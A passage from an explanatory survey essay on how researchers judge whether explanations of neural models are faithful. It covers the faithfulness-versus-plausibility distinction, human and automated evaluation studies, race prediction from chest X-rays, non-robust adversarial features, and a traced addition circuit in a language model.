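# Judging whether explanations of neural models are correct: the limits of automated and human evaluation

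## What would make an explanation of a neural model correct?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through many simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines the rules it follows by adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Someone with a copy of the network can read every weight and repeat every step, but usually still cannot explain why it labeled one chest X-ray "pneumonia" and not the next.

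Here, an explanation is any claim about why a model gave an output or what some part of the model does. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives postal-code sorting as an example of a system that people use without explanations. It attributes the demand for explanations to goals that developers cannot fully specify. For example, no one can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or every way in which a loan model might discriminate. An explanation lets a person check the model's reasoning against such goals, but if the explanation is wrong about the model, the check can be wrong too.

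### Four kinds of explanation

The most familiar kind of explanation is a heat map. A method called feature attribution scores each part of the input by its importance to the output, and software draws the scores as colours over the picture or text. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) made heat maps for two image classifiers trained to recognise the same everyday objects. On a photograph of a horse, the map for a neural network highlighted the horse and its rider. The map for an older type of classifier, a Fisher vector model, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag. Removing the tag lowered this classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The neural network also relied on an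 irrelevant feature, recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding that software adds at the borders to make a picture square.

Other explanations describe what happens inside a network. A neuron is one of the network's small computing elements, and it produces a number, its activation, for each piece of input. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron had few connections. A Python string must close with the same type of quote mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers labelled one neuron a "quote detector" because its activation is positive at either type of opening mark, and another a "quote type classifier" because its activation is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.

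A circuit is a set of components that carry out a task together. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text. In the same model, a later attention head uses the quote detector to find the opening mark and copies the quote type classifier's output to the end of the string, where that output determines which mark comes next. The whole circuit has twelve nodes and nine connections.

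A model can also explain its answer in writing. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, use examples from film reviews, one of which praises "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy". A heat map might mark the word "best", while a written explanation would be a sentence about the reviewer's enthusiasm. A user can get such a sentence from a modern language model just by asking. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes these self-explanations as fluent and easy to elicit, and cites several studies that cast doubt on whether they match how the model reached its answer.

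### Faithful or merely convincing

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged their field to distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They complained that many researchers confused the two or never stated which they were measuring.

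An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and the reverse is also possible. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, give an extreme example of each. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince no one. If a researcher asked the intended readers which features they would use to make the prediction, then presented their answers as the explanation of the model, the readers would find it entirely plausible, but it would have no connection to the model.

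In a less artificial case, developers can train a text generator on explanations that people have written and attach it to a classifier. The generator learns to produce the sort of reason a person would give, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that nothing guarantees this reason is faithful to how the classifier reached its prediction. They consider a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of this sort, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because the judge has no reason to be suspicious. In the reverse case, the horse classifier, the heat map centred on a corner of the picture and looked like a malfunction, but the cutting and pasting showed that it was accurate.

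An explanation can look odd because the model itself behaves oddly or because the explanation is wrong, and the oddness alone isn't enough to determine which. For example, a heat map for a film-review classifier might highlight "the" and "a" but not "awesome". Lyu and colleagues note that the classifier may really depend on "the" and "a" because of some quirk in its training data, or it may depend on "awesome" and the heat map may be wrong.

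### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against sorting explanations into faithful and unfaithful ones. An explanation that a person can understand is much simpler than the model, so it leaves information out and will not match the model's reasoning on some inputs. A critic who searches long enough will find such an input, and under a strict yes-or-no standard one counterexample is enough to reject the whole method. They called the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and observed that the field kept producing negative results in this way.

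Instead, they ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. A method might be good enough for classifying film reviews but poor for answering questions. It might also be reliable for one group of similar inputs but unreliable for others. The quote-mark circuit is an example of the second possibility. Gao and colleagues are confident of their account on the narrow task they studied, but they found that only some of the circuit's nodes kept exactly the same meaning across the model's whole training data.

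On the graded view, somebody has to measure the degree of faithfulness and decide how much is enough. Jacovi and Goldberg left that as a challenge to the field, and three years later the updated survey by Lyu and colleagues still found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness, only a variety of tests whose results often disagree. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how differences in degree affect the people who use explanations. They showed 200 people heat maps over simulated time series and asked them to predict a classifier's decisions. The highlighted stretch overlapped the truly decisive stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the group. The researchers could set these percentages only because they had invented the classifier. People predicted less accurately at 70 and 55 per cent than at 100, while the comparison between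 85 and 100 was inconclusive. Some loss of faithfulness may therefore be harmless in practice, though the experiment did not establish where harm begins.

### Three questions inside one word

People who call an explanation "correct" may mean that the model uses the pattern the explanation describes, that the pattern predicts the outcome on new data, or that the pattern is a cause of the outcome. Even a perfectly faithful explanation, which is correct in the first sense, can mislead someone who takes it to be correct in another.

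A well-known medical case shows how all three can differ. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. One system, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The rule accurately described the model, because it was part of the model. It also matched the hospital records, in which asthmatic patients did die less often. But asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia. Doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. The project's neural networks were more accurate, but the team decided not to use them on patients. The team presumed that the networks had also learned the asthma rule, and could not tell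 what similar rules they might contain.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) argue in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* that the error lay in how the model was used. It estimated a patient's chance of surviving with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know the chance of surviving if sent home. On this reading, the asthma rule is valid for the first purpose but dangerous for deciding whom to send home. A valid pattern is a regularity that still predicts the outcome on new data from the setting where the model is used, so validity depends on the setting. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts well in the training data but fails elsewhere, as the source tag on the horse pictures would almost anywhere outside that photo collection. An unfamiliar pattern is one that people do not know of or would reject on sight, and it may be either valid or a shortcut.

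A model can use a feature that does not predict the outcome by itself. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model uses the patient's age to correct the reading, even though age alone reveals nothing about the disease. In the simplest version, Y is the outcome, X₂ is a quantity unrelated to Y, and the measurement is X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model computes X₁ + X₂ = Y. Both inputs have a weight of one, but X₂ alone cannot help predict Y. A heat map that scores X₂ as important describes the formula accurately, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that X₂ is a sign of the disease. Haufe and colleagues also doubt that "using a feature" is a clear notion, because the output in this example is statistically independent of X₂. They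 want researchers to define a separate standard of correctness for each purpose.

Designers of attribution methods have to choose between these questions whether they notice it or not. Many such methods compute Shapley values, an idea from game theory. The method reveals the features of an input one at a time, records how much each newly revealed feature changes the model's expected output, and averages the change over all possible orders. The result depends on what stands in for the features not yet revealed. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two answers:

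- The interventional version ignores any correlation between the revealed and the hidden features. In a linear model, the score of a feature is then its weight multiplied by the distance of its value from the average, and a feature that the model does not contain scores zero.
- The observational version fills in the values that usually accompany the revealed ones. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years without giving it body mass index, and body mass index still received a share of the importance, because it correlates with features that the model did contain.

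They argue that interventional and observational scores suit different purposes. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's particular model, and interventional scores were the better guide to changing its output. A biologist searching for genes that affect a drug response cares little about any one model. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, observational scores identified more of the 40. Six years later, *ExplainerPFN* (2026) still treats the choice as unresolved. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), either kind of attribution score shows causation in real data only under assumptions about how the data arose. Researchers rarely state these assumptions, and the assumptions hold even more rarely.

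The word "correct" is most safely reserved for faithfulness alone. Whether a pattern is valid and whether it plays a causal role are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

### Why there is no answer key

A prediction can be checked against the actual outcome. If a model forecasts that a patient will survive, the hospital eventually learns whether the patient did, but no similar record exists for the reasoning behind the forecast. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of an online textbook, states that real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations and that only simulated data can supply something resembling it.

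Every weight in a neural model is open to inspection, but the weights are what needs explaining, and no agreed procedure turns them into the one right summary. The model's outputs do not determine which explanation is correct either. Lyu and colleagues give the example of two sorting algorithms that return the same list for every possible input but work by entirely different steps. Human annotations show what people look for in an input, which may differ from what the model uses. A researcher can check whether a heat map falls inside a radiologist's outline of a tumour, but the model may have reached the same diagnosis from something else in the image. Haufe and colleagues warn that an expert may reject a correct explanation because the model relies on a statistical pattern that nobody yet knows about. A reader also cannot simply recognise a faithful explanation, since, as Jacovi and Goldberg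 remark, anyone who understood the model that well would not need one.

### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers have no known correct explanations to compare against, so they gather indirect evidence. Most still describe this evidence in the terms that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017.

| Level | Who takes part | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing their real work | Radiologists use fracture-detection software with its explanations |
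| Human-grounded | Lay people on a simplified task | Participants choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A computer scores the explanation by a formal proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree |

Tests on the real task give the most direct evidence that an explanation is useful. Doshi-Velez and Kim want these tests to include a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation from another person would have helped. Such tests are slow and expensive, and Madsen and colleagues report that researchers on language models rarely run them. Simplified tasks are cheaper and allow more participants. If participants use the explanation to predict the model's output, the test measures simulatability. Automated proxies are the least expensive, and Doshi-Velez and Kim considered them most appropriate after experiments with people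 had validated them.

Doshi-Velez and Kim built their scheme to measure interpretability, which they defined as the ability to present something in understandable terms to a human. This limits its use for judging correctness, because an explanation can be understandable, even useful, without being faithful. Later researchers extended the automated level to cover faithfulness as well. Madsen and colleagues, for instance, use "functionally-grounded" for whether an explanation accurately reflects the model. Most machine-learning research relies on automated tests meant to measure faithfulness, but these tests rest on assumptions of their own. Baer and colleagues found user studies comparatively rare, and before their own experiment they knew of none that had varied correctness in controlled steps to see whether more faithful explanations help people understand the model better.

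## Why can people not judge correctness by reading the explanation?

The simplest way to check an explanation is to ask someone who knows the subject whether it looks right. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners how they had evaluated explanations in a recent project. The most common answer, at 44.1 per cent, was comparison with expert knowledge. Another 23.5 per cent said they had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

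Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot measure an explanation's faithfulness by reading it. Suppose a heat map for a film-review classifier highlights the word "awesome". To judge whether the map is faithful, a reader has to compare it with what the classifier computed. But readers who need the map do not know what the classifier computed, so they can only compare the map with their own idea of how to tell a good review from a bad one. Their ratings therefore measure plausibility, which is how well the explanation fits their expectations. Adding more readers makes the rating steadier but does not change what it measures. For similar reasons, people cannot produce a reliable training set by labelling explanations as faithful or unfaithful.

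People can't judge correctness by reading the explanation alone, but they may be able to if they have other information about the model. An engineer who knows that a loan model never receives the applicant's age can reject an explanation that lists age among its inputs. The researchers who cut the source tag out of the horse picture saw the classifier's score change, which confirmed that their odd heat map was accurate. Expertise in the subject is no substitute for this kind of information, since a film critic may understand reviews well without knowing anything about the classifier.

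### Helpful explanations that describe nothing

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject tests of faithfulness that ignore people's opinions and measure whether they work better with explanations than without them. They imagine a system that explains a model's answers by drawing a heat map over the text. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find highlighted nouns more convincing than highlighted commas, so they tend to accept the correct answers and doubt the wrong ones. This improves their decisions, but the heat maps are not faithful, because the system randomly chooses what to show as important to the model.

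Building this system would require already knowing which answers were wrong, but a weaker form of the same effect can occur. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that users will perform better whenever the plausibility of the explanations correlates with the model's accuracy, whether or not the explanations are faithful.

### Scoring against evidence that people marked

Asking people about every explanation is slow, so researchers often collect human answers once and reuse them. The ERASER benchmark, which DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, contains texts in which annotators marked the passages that support the correct answer. A program then measures how far an explanation agrees with the marks. A common score is intersection over union, which is the number of words that both the annotator and the explanation marked, divided by the number that either of them marked. If each marks ten words and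 five coincide, the score is 5/15, or one third. For pictures, annotators outline the relevant object, and a score called the pointing game counts how often the hottest point of the heat map falls inside the outline. (ERASER also has scores that ignore the human marks and instead delete words and rerun the model.)

A program computes the overlap scores, but the annotations still reflect people's expectations. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that such scores assume a classifier relies on the features a person would use, which is often untrue. On the horse pictures, an annotator would outline the horse, so the accurate heat map, centred on the source tag, would score close to zero. A program that outlined the horse without consulting the classifier would score perfectly. Overlap scores penalise faithful explanations of any model that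 uses different evidence from people, whether it has learned a shortcut or a valid pattern that nobody knew about. They also work badly for explanations of the model's mistakes, which users need too, because annotators mark the evidence for the correct answer.

Plausibility is nevertheless a popular criterion. In a review of 312 papers that introduced explanation methods between 2014 and 2020, 181 included some quantitative evaluation, and 68 of those measured plausibility, more than measured any other quality. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin et al., 2023) cites these figures and recommends that researchers stop using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods. The paper compares an explanation method to the lenses of a telescope: the method is meant to show the model's decision process, so what it shows should not be judged against human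 knowledge of the subject.

Jin and colleagues separate two effects that a plausibility score mixes together. If developers keep the explanation method fixed and train the model until its explanations look more human, the model may learn better features, but the explanation method does not improve. If they keep the model fixed and choose the most plausible explanation method, the explanations of the model's wrong predictions become more convincing too. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction "misleading". They also describe an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which explanations that deliberately hid a bail model's unfairness increased 47 law students' trust in it.

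Jin and colleagues also prove that if an explanation's plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, a person who relies on plausibility cannot work with the model to outperform both the model alone and the person alone. For example, if the person is right 70 per cent of the time, the model is right 80 per cent of the time, and the person accepts the model's answer in a random half of cases and otherwise uses their own, the team is right 75 per cent of the time. To do better than 80 per cent, the person has to accept the model's correct answers more readily than its wrong ones, so the explanations must be more plausible when the model is right. In earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, the same group had found no such difference in plausibility.

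The punctuation system would meet this condition perfectly. Jin and colleagues can safely set the condition only because they assume the explanations are already reasonably faithful. The condition can guide work on making faithful explanations useful, but some other test has to establish that they are faithful.

An explanation can also be understandable without being plausible. In one of their examples, a classifier identifies a bee by the flower it is sitting on. A heat map over the flower may only puzzle the reader, but adding a caption that names the flower makes the model's reasoning clear, even to someone who thinks it is bad.

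### Measuring performance instead of opinion

People's opinions of an explanation measure its plausibility, so several groups have instead tested what people can do with it. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked whether explanations help people predict a model's output. They collected 2,166 answers from 32 undergraduates about two classifiers, one for film reviews and one that used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

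In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with the model's output and predicted the output for an edited version, first without and then with an explanation of the original. Hase and Bansal never explained the test inputs, because an explanation often gives away the output. In the forward test, they also made sure that the model was wrong on half of the inputs, so that participants could not do well just by giving the right answer.

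Only two of the five explanation methods produced a clear gain:

- LIME, which approximates the model around one input with a simple weighted sum, raised accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71 per cent.
- A method that compares each input with remembered training examples raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, from about 63 per cent.

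The other estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output, and these ratings did not predict whether they then answered correctly. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Hase and Bansal caution that they have not ruled out a relationship, but if there is none, people's ratings of an explanation's quality are a poor guide even to its usefulness.

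In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested four kinds of visual explanation in 19 studies with 950 online participants. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With heat maps from Grad-CAM, a widely used method, they believed 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions about bird species and 67.2 per cent of the incorrect ones. In a harder task, they saw four possible answers, each with an explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM, they chose correctly 71.2 per cent of the time when the model had been right about the bird and 26.4 per cent of the time when it had been wrong. Guessing would have given 25 per cent.

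One of the four methods, BagNet, is a model that computes a heat map for each possible answer, adds up the values in each map, and predicts the answer with the highest total. Its heat maps are therefore part of the computation and can hardly be unfaithful to it. But when participants had to pick out the model's prediction from four of these maps, they succeeded in 50.4 per cent of the bird pictures that the model got right and 30.0 per cent of those it got wrong. The maps looked too similar for participants to judge by eye which had the highest total. Kim and colleagues also compared three overlap scores with people's answers about Grad-CAM, and found almost no correlation between the scores and participants' confidence in the predictions.

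Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people and gave each of them only one kind of explanation, or none, to prevent practice on one from affecting another. Participants learned from a few explained examples and then predicted the classifier's output on new pictures without any explanation. The results depended on the task:

- One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the last session, participants without explanations predicted it correctly 62.9 per cent of the time, and those who had studied Grad-CAM maps 84.1 per cent.
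- Another separated two families of leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart. Three of the six methods helped, though less than the best ones had with the wolves.
- A third often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no method helped people predict its answers.

Colin and colleagues suspect that heat maps failed on the foxes because they show where to look but not what matters there. A map can highlight an ear, but the reader still doesn't know whether the model responds to its pointed tip or its broad base. They also compared how useful explanations were with a popular automated score for faithfulness, which measures how far the classifier's score falls when the most highlighted pixels are removed. The relationship was weak and possibly negative. The experiment can't show whether this is because faithful explanations are often hard to use or because the automated score is a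 poor measure of faithfulness.

These participants were mostly lay people doing invented tasks. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) worked with three professional fraud analysts at an online merchant. The analysts reviewed 500 real transactions under each of seven conditions and could approve, decline or escalate each transaction. Two conditions were placebos, in which the "explanation" listed randomly chosen features or irrelevant details such as the last digits of an internet address.

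| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost to wrong decisions | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and the model's fraud score | 8.9% | 51 |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP explanation | 9.7% | 67 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter explanation | 10.0% | 66 |
| Data, score and LIME explanation | 11.6% | 58 |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 |
| Data, score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 |

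The fraud score made the analysts faster. The three real explanation methods did not significantly improve their decisions, and two of them significantly slowed the analysts down. Yet with real explanations, the analysts said they were sure of their decisions over ten percentage points more often than with the score alone. They reported less confidence with the placebos, so they noticed a difference between the placebos and real explanations. This is some evidence in favour of human judgement, but the real explanations may only have seemed more plausible, because a working fraud model probably relies on details that an analyst would also consider relevant.

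The experiment had only three analysts, and they saw the conditions in sequence, with the placebos last. The results of human studies can also change with the study's design. In the closest earlier study, from 2021, Jesus and colleagues tested the same three methods with the same three analysts and concluded that explanations improved accuracy. But they had raised the share of fraud to half of all transactions and counted every error equally, whereas Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real rate of 15 per cent and weighted errors by their cost to the merchant.

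Newer studies test explanations in words and also find a gap between people's confidence and their performance. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. When the volunteers could also read GPT-4's explanation of the first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample was too small to measure small effects well. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction after reading an explanation that the researchers called "persuasive but not diagnostic". One did so after reasoning that the model would call police work dangerous because the explanation compared mail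 carriers to people in more dangerous jobs.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a much larger benefit. Participants saw the actions of a software agent with an unfamiliar pattern of behaviour, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. With the new method's explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times the odds with no explanation or with explanations from either of two simpler methods. Explanations by human experts worked about as well as the new method's. The results may differ from those for GPT-4 because a sentence can describe an agent's regular habit more easily than the way a language model answers general questions.

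### What only people can show

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations have value only if the people who receive them can understand and use them, which researchers can't find out without involving those people. A perfectly faithful explanation may be useless. For example, a rejected loan applicant can't act on an accurate explanation that the bank would have approved someone of a different age. An automated faithfulness score would not reflect this problem. Jin and colleagues agree, and regard experiments with people as the gold standard for measuring usefulness, with computed scores as a cheaper approximation.

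Such experiments are still uncommon in machine learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its classification, 56 per cent of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11 per cent included a user study.

This defence of human evaluation is compatible with most of what Jacovi and Goldberg say. Moshkovitz and colleagues want studies to measure whether explanations improve performance on a task, "rather than whether users find them plausible, satisfying, or faithful". They treat faithfulness as a separate requirement for most purposes. One exception is a user who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. The punctuation system would serve that user well, but it would not help an auditor who wants to know whether a model discriminates, because the auditor needs a true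 account of what the model does. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) also treats usefulness as a third quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

### Does predicting the model measure correctness?

Among tests with people, simulatability most plausibly measures faithfulness, because it scores participants' predictions against the model's actual output on new inputs, so their taste does not affect the score. Jacovi and Goldberg list it among the field's working definitions of faithfulness. Under that definition, an explanation is unfaithful if using it to imitate the model leads people to decisions that differ from the model's.

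Whether the punctuation system would pass depends on the design of the test. Suppose that a film-review classifier has two possible answers and that participants can tell a good review from a bad one. If they see the explanation while predicting, they can tell from highlighted commas that the classifier is wrong, give the opposite of the right answer, and so predict the classifier perfectly. If they see explanations only for earlier examples, they learn nothing about the next review from the random words, and their accuracy does not improve. Colin and colleagues withheld explanations during the test to prevent such leaks. Leaks can also occur when explanations accompany only the earlier examples. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as the participants and hid the names of the classes. They found that an explanation giving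 only the name of the predicted class beat every real method they compared it with.

If people predict a model's behaviour clearly better with an explanation, in a test that prevents leaks and guessing, that is evidence that the explanation contained something true about the behaviour. An explanation can do well on such a test even if people would reject it on sight. A heat map that highlights snow looks like a poor explanation of "wolf" and would overlap little with an outline of the animal, but it helped participants predict the classifier's output. Baer and colleagues also found that less faithful heat maps led to less accurate predictions.

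A gain in prediction accuracy does not establish that the model reasons the way the explanation describes. Suppose that every horse picture in a collection carried a source tag and no other picture did. A classifier that looked only at the tag would identify every horse correctly, and the false explanation "it recognises the animal's shape" would let people predict its answers without error. Only a picture that had one without the other would expose the mistake. The result of a simulatability test therefore depends on the inputs researchers choose. In Hong and Roth's study, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6, depending on how they wrote the follow-up questions. They state that their results do not show that the explanations are faithful.

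When explanations do not improve people's predictions, the result is even harder to interpret than a gain, because researchers cannot tell from the scores alone whether the explanations were false or only hard to use. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants had trouble remembering what they had learned by the time they had to predict. BagNet's heat maps were part of the model's own computation, yet people still could not work out its predictions from them.

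## Can a model be right for reasons that people would reject?

Some models make accurate predictions from patterns that people cannot see or would dismiss, so a faithful explanation of such a model can seem implausible. Other models rely on patterns that people are right to distrust, and the two cases can look the same from the explanation alone. Judging explanations by their plausibility would do little harm if models relied only on patterns that people already know, because an expert could then recognise a faithful explanation.

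### Recognising race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict a patient's race from scans, which radiologists generally believe do not reveal it. They used patients' self-reported race and treated it as a social category, not a biological one. Their main data were three collections of chest X-rays, each from more than 50,000 patients.

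The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of a group than to a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For Black patients, the networks reached 0.94 to 0.99 on new X-rays from the collection they were trained on, and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other two collections. Networks for other kinds of scan reached 0.81 on mammograms and up to 0.96 on chest CT scans. Whatever pattern the networks use is valid for predicting recorded race, because it works at hospitals that played no part in the training.

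Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out what the pattern was. They tested the explanations that a doctor might suggest:

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Predict race from density alone, then from density and age | 0.54, then 0.61 |
| Different illnesses | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.61 and 0.57 in two collections |
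| All of these at once | Predict race from age, sex, diagnoses and build | 0.65 at best |
| Bone density | Clip the brightest parts of the X-rays, then use the images | 0.94 or higher |

The first four tests gave much lower scores than the images did, and the fifth barely reduced the networks' accuracy. The networks also recognised race in X-rays with no sign of disease.

The pattern had no clear location either. In most cases, the networks were almost as accurate with one ninth of the picture as with the whole. When the researchers covered the regions that heat maps had marked as important, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. The networks also performed well when the researchers filtered out everything except fine detail, leaving pictures that the radiologists on the team could not recognize as X-rays. The team could not identify any image feature that accounted for the result.

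The tests are not conclusive, because clipping bright pixels may leave some bone in the picture, and a combination of many weak clues could still explain part of the accuracy. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues reached an AUC of only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that its training method explains the low score, but they had no access to its data. Still, a radiologist would probably find "the network measures bone density" a far more reasonable explanation than "the network uses something spread across the whole picture", but the experiments give more support to the second.

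A network that can recognise race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. Gichoya and colleagues had also predicted race from the internal activity of a network trained to detect disease. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues repeated this test by keeping such a network fixed and training only a new final layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the racial group. It was almost the same, 0.77 to 0.79, when they started from a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 when they started from random weights. The test therefore shows that the network contains information about race, but not that its diagnoses depend on it. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that their disease models used race, though they could not exclude a weak effect.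 Saying that a biased diagnosis relied on the patient's race might sound convincing, but it would need separate evidence.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) cites the race study and networks that predict a patient's sex from retinal photographs as evidence that medical models may rely on image attributes that only AI uses. People might be able to learn these attributes, or the attributes might resemble the changes in an adversarial example, a picture altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer.

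*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the alterations in adversarial examples often work by changing something that really does predict the right answer. Many researchers had previously regarded these examples as malfunctions. The paper's definitions use a simple case with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number, adjusted so that its average is zero.

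- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, which means that it correlates with the correct label.
- A useful feature is robust if the average stays above zero even after an adversary has made the most damaging small change to every picture.

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust. It does not favor the features a person would look for, such as the shape of a dog's ears.

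To test whether features invisible to people are enough for classification, the team built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training picture, they chose a class at random and altered the picture very slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class.
3. They gave the altered picture the new class as its label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now carry the label "cat".
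4. They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

A person would learn nothing from such a training set. But the new classifier correctly labelled 63.3 per cent of ordinary pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, where guessing would score 10 per cent. A classifier trained on the original pictures scored 95.3 per cent. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection, the figures were 87.9 and 96.6 per cent.

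One objection is that the alterations might add faint traces of visible features, such as a hint of a cat's outline. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Goh that found a small effect of this kind, but a second version of their experiment makes it unlikely that such traces explain the whole result. The team chose the new labels by a fixed rule, so that, for instance, every dog became a "cat". The visible features then consistently matched the wrong class, so a classifier that learned them would do worse on ordinary pictures. The classifier trained on these images still scored 43.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 per cent on restricted ImageNet.

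These features are valid patterns in ordinary pictures, but anyone who can tamper with the pictures can exploit them. Not every adversarial example depends on such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed some from which a new classifier could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if the features were as useful as ordinary ones, they should also help networks that learn in other ways, not only classifiers trained on labels.

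Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no one can expect explanations to be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as models rely on non-robust features. They think the remedy is to change how models learn, because leaving the strange features out of an explanation only hides them. Their conclusion about explanations may be too strong. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, people could understand some faithful explanations that include these features, even if they cannot see the alterations that exploit them.

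### Adding without carrying

In the image experiments, nobody could say exactly what the networks had detected. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model's unfamiliar method is easy to describe. The researchers studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the network and traced which of the stand-in's units affected the answer.

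Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer, with units for "something near 36" plus "something near 60" activating a unit for sums near 92. The other determines the last digit, with a unit for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activating a unit for sums that end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

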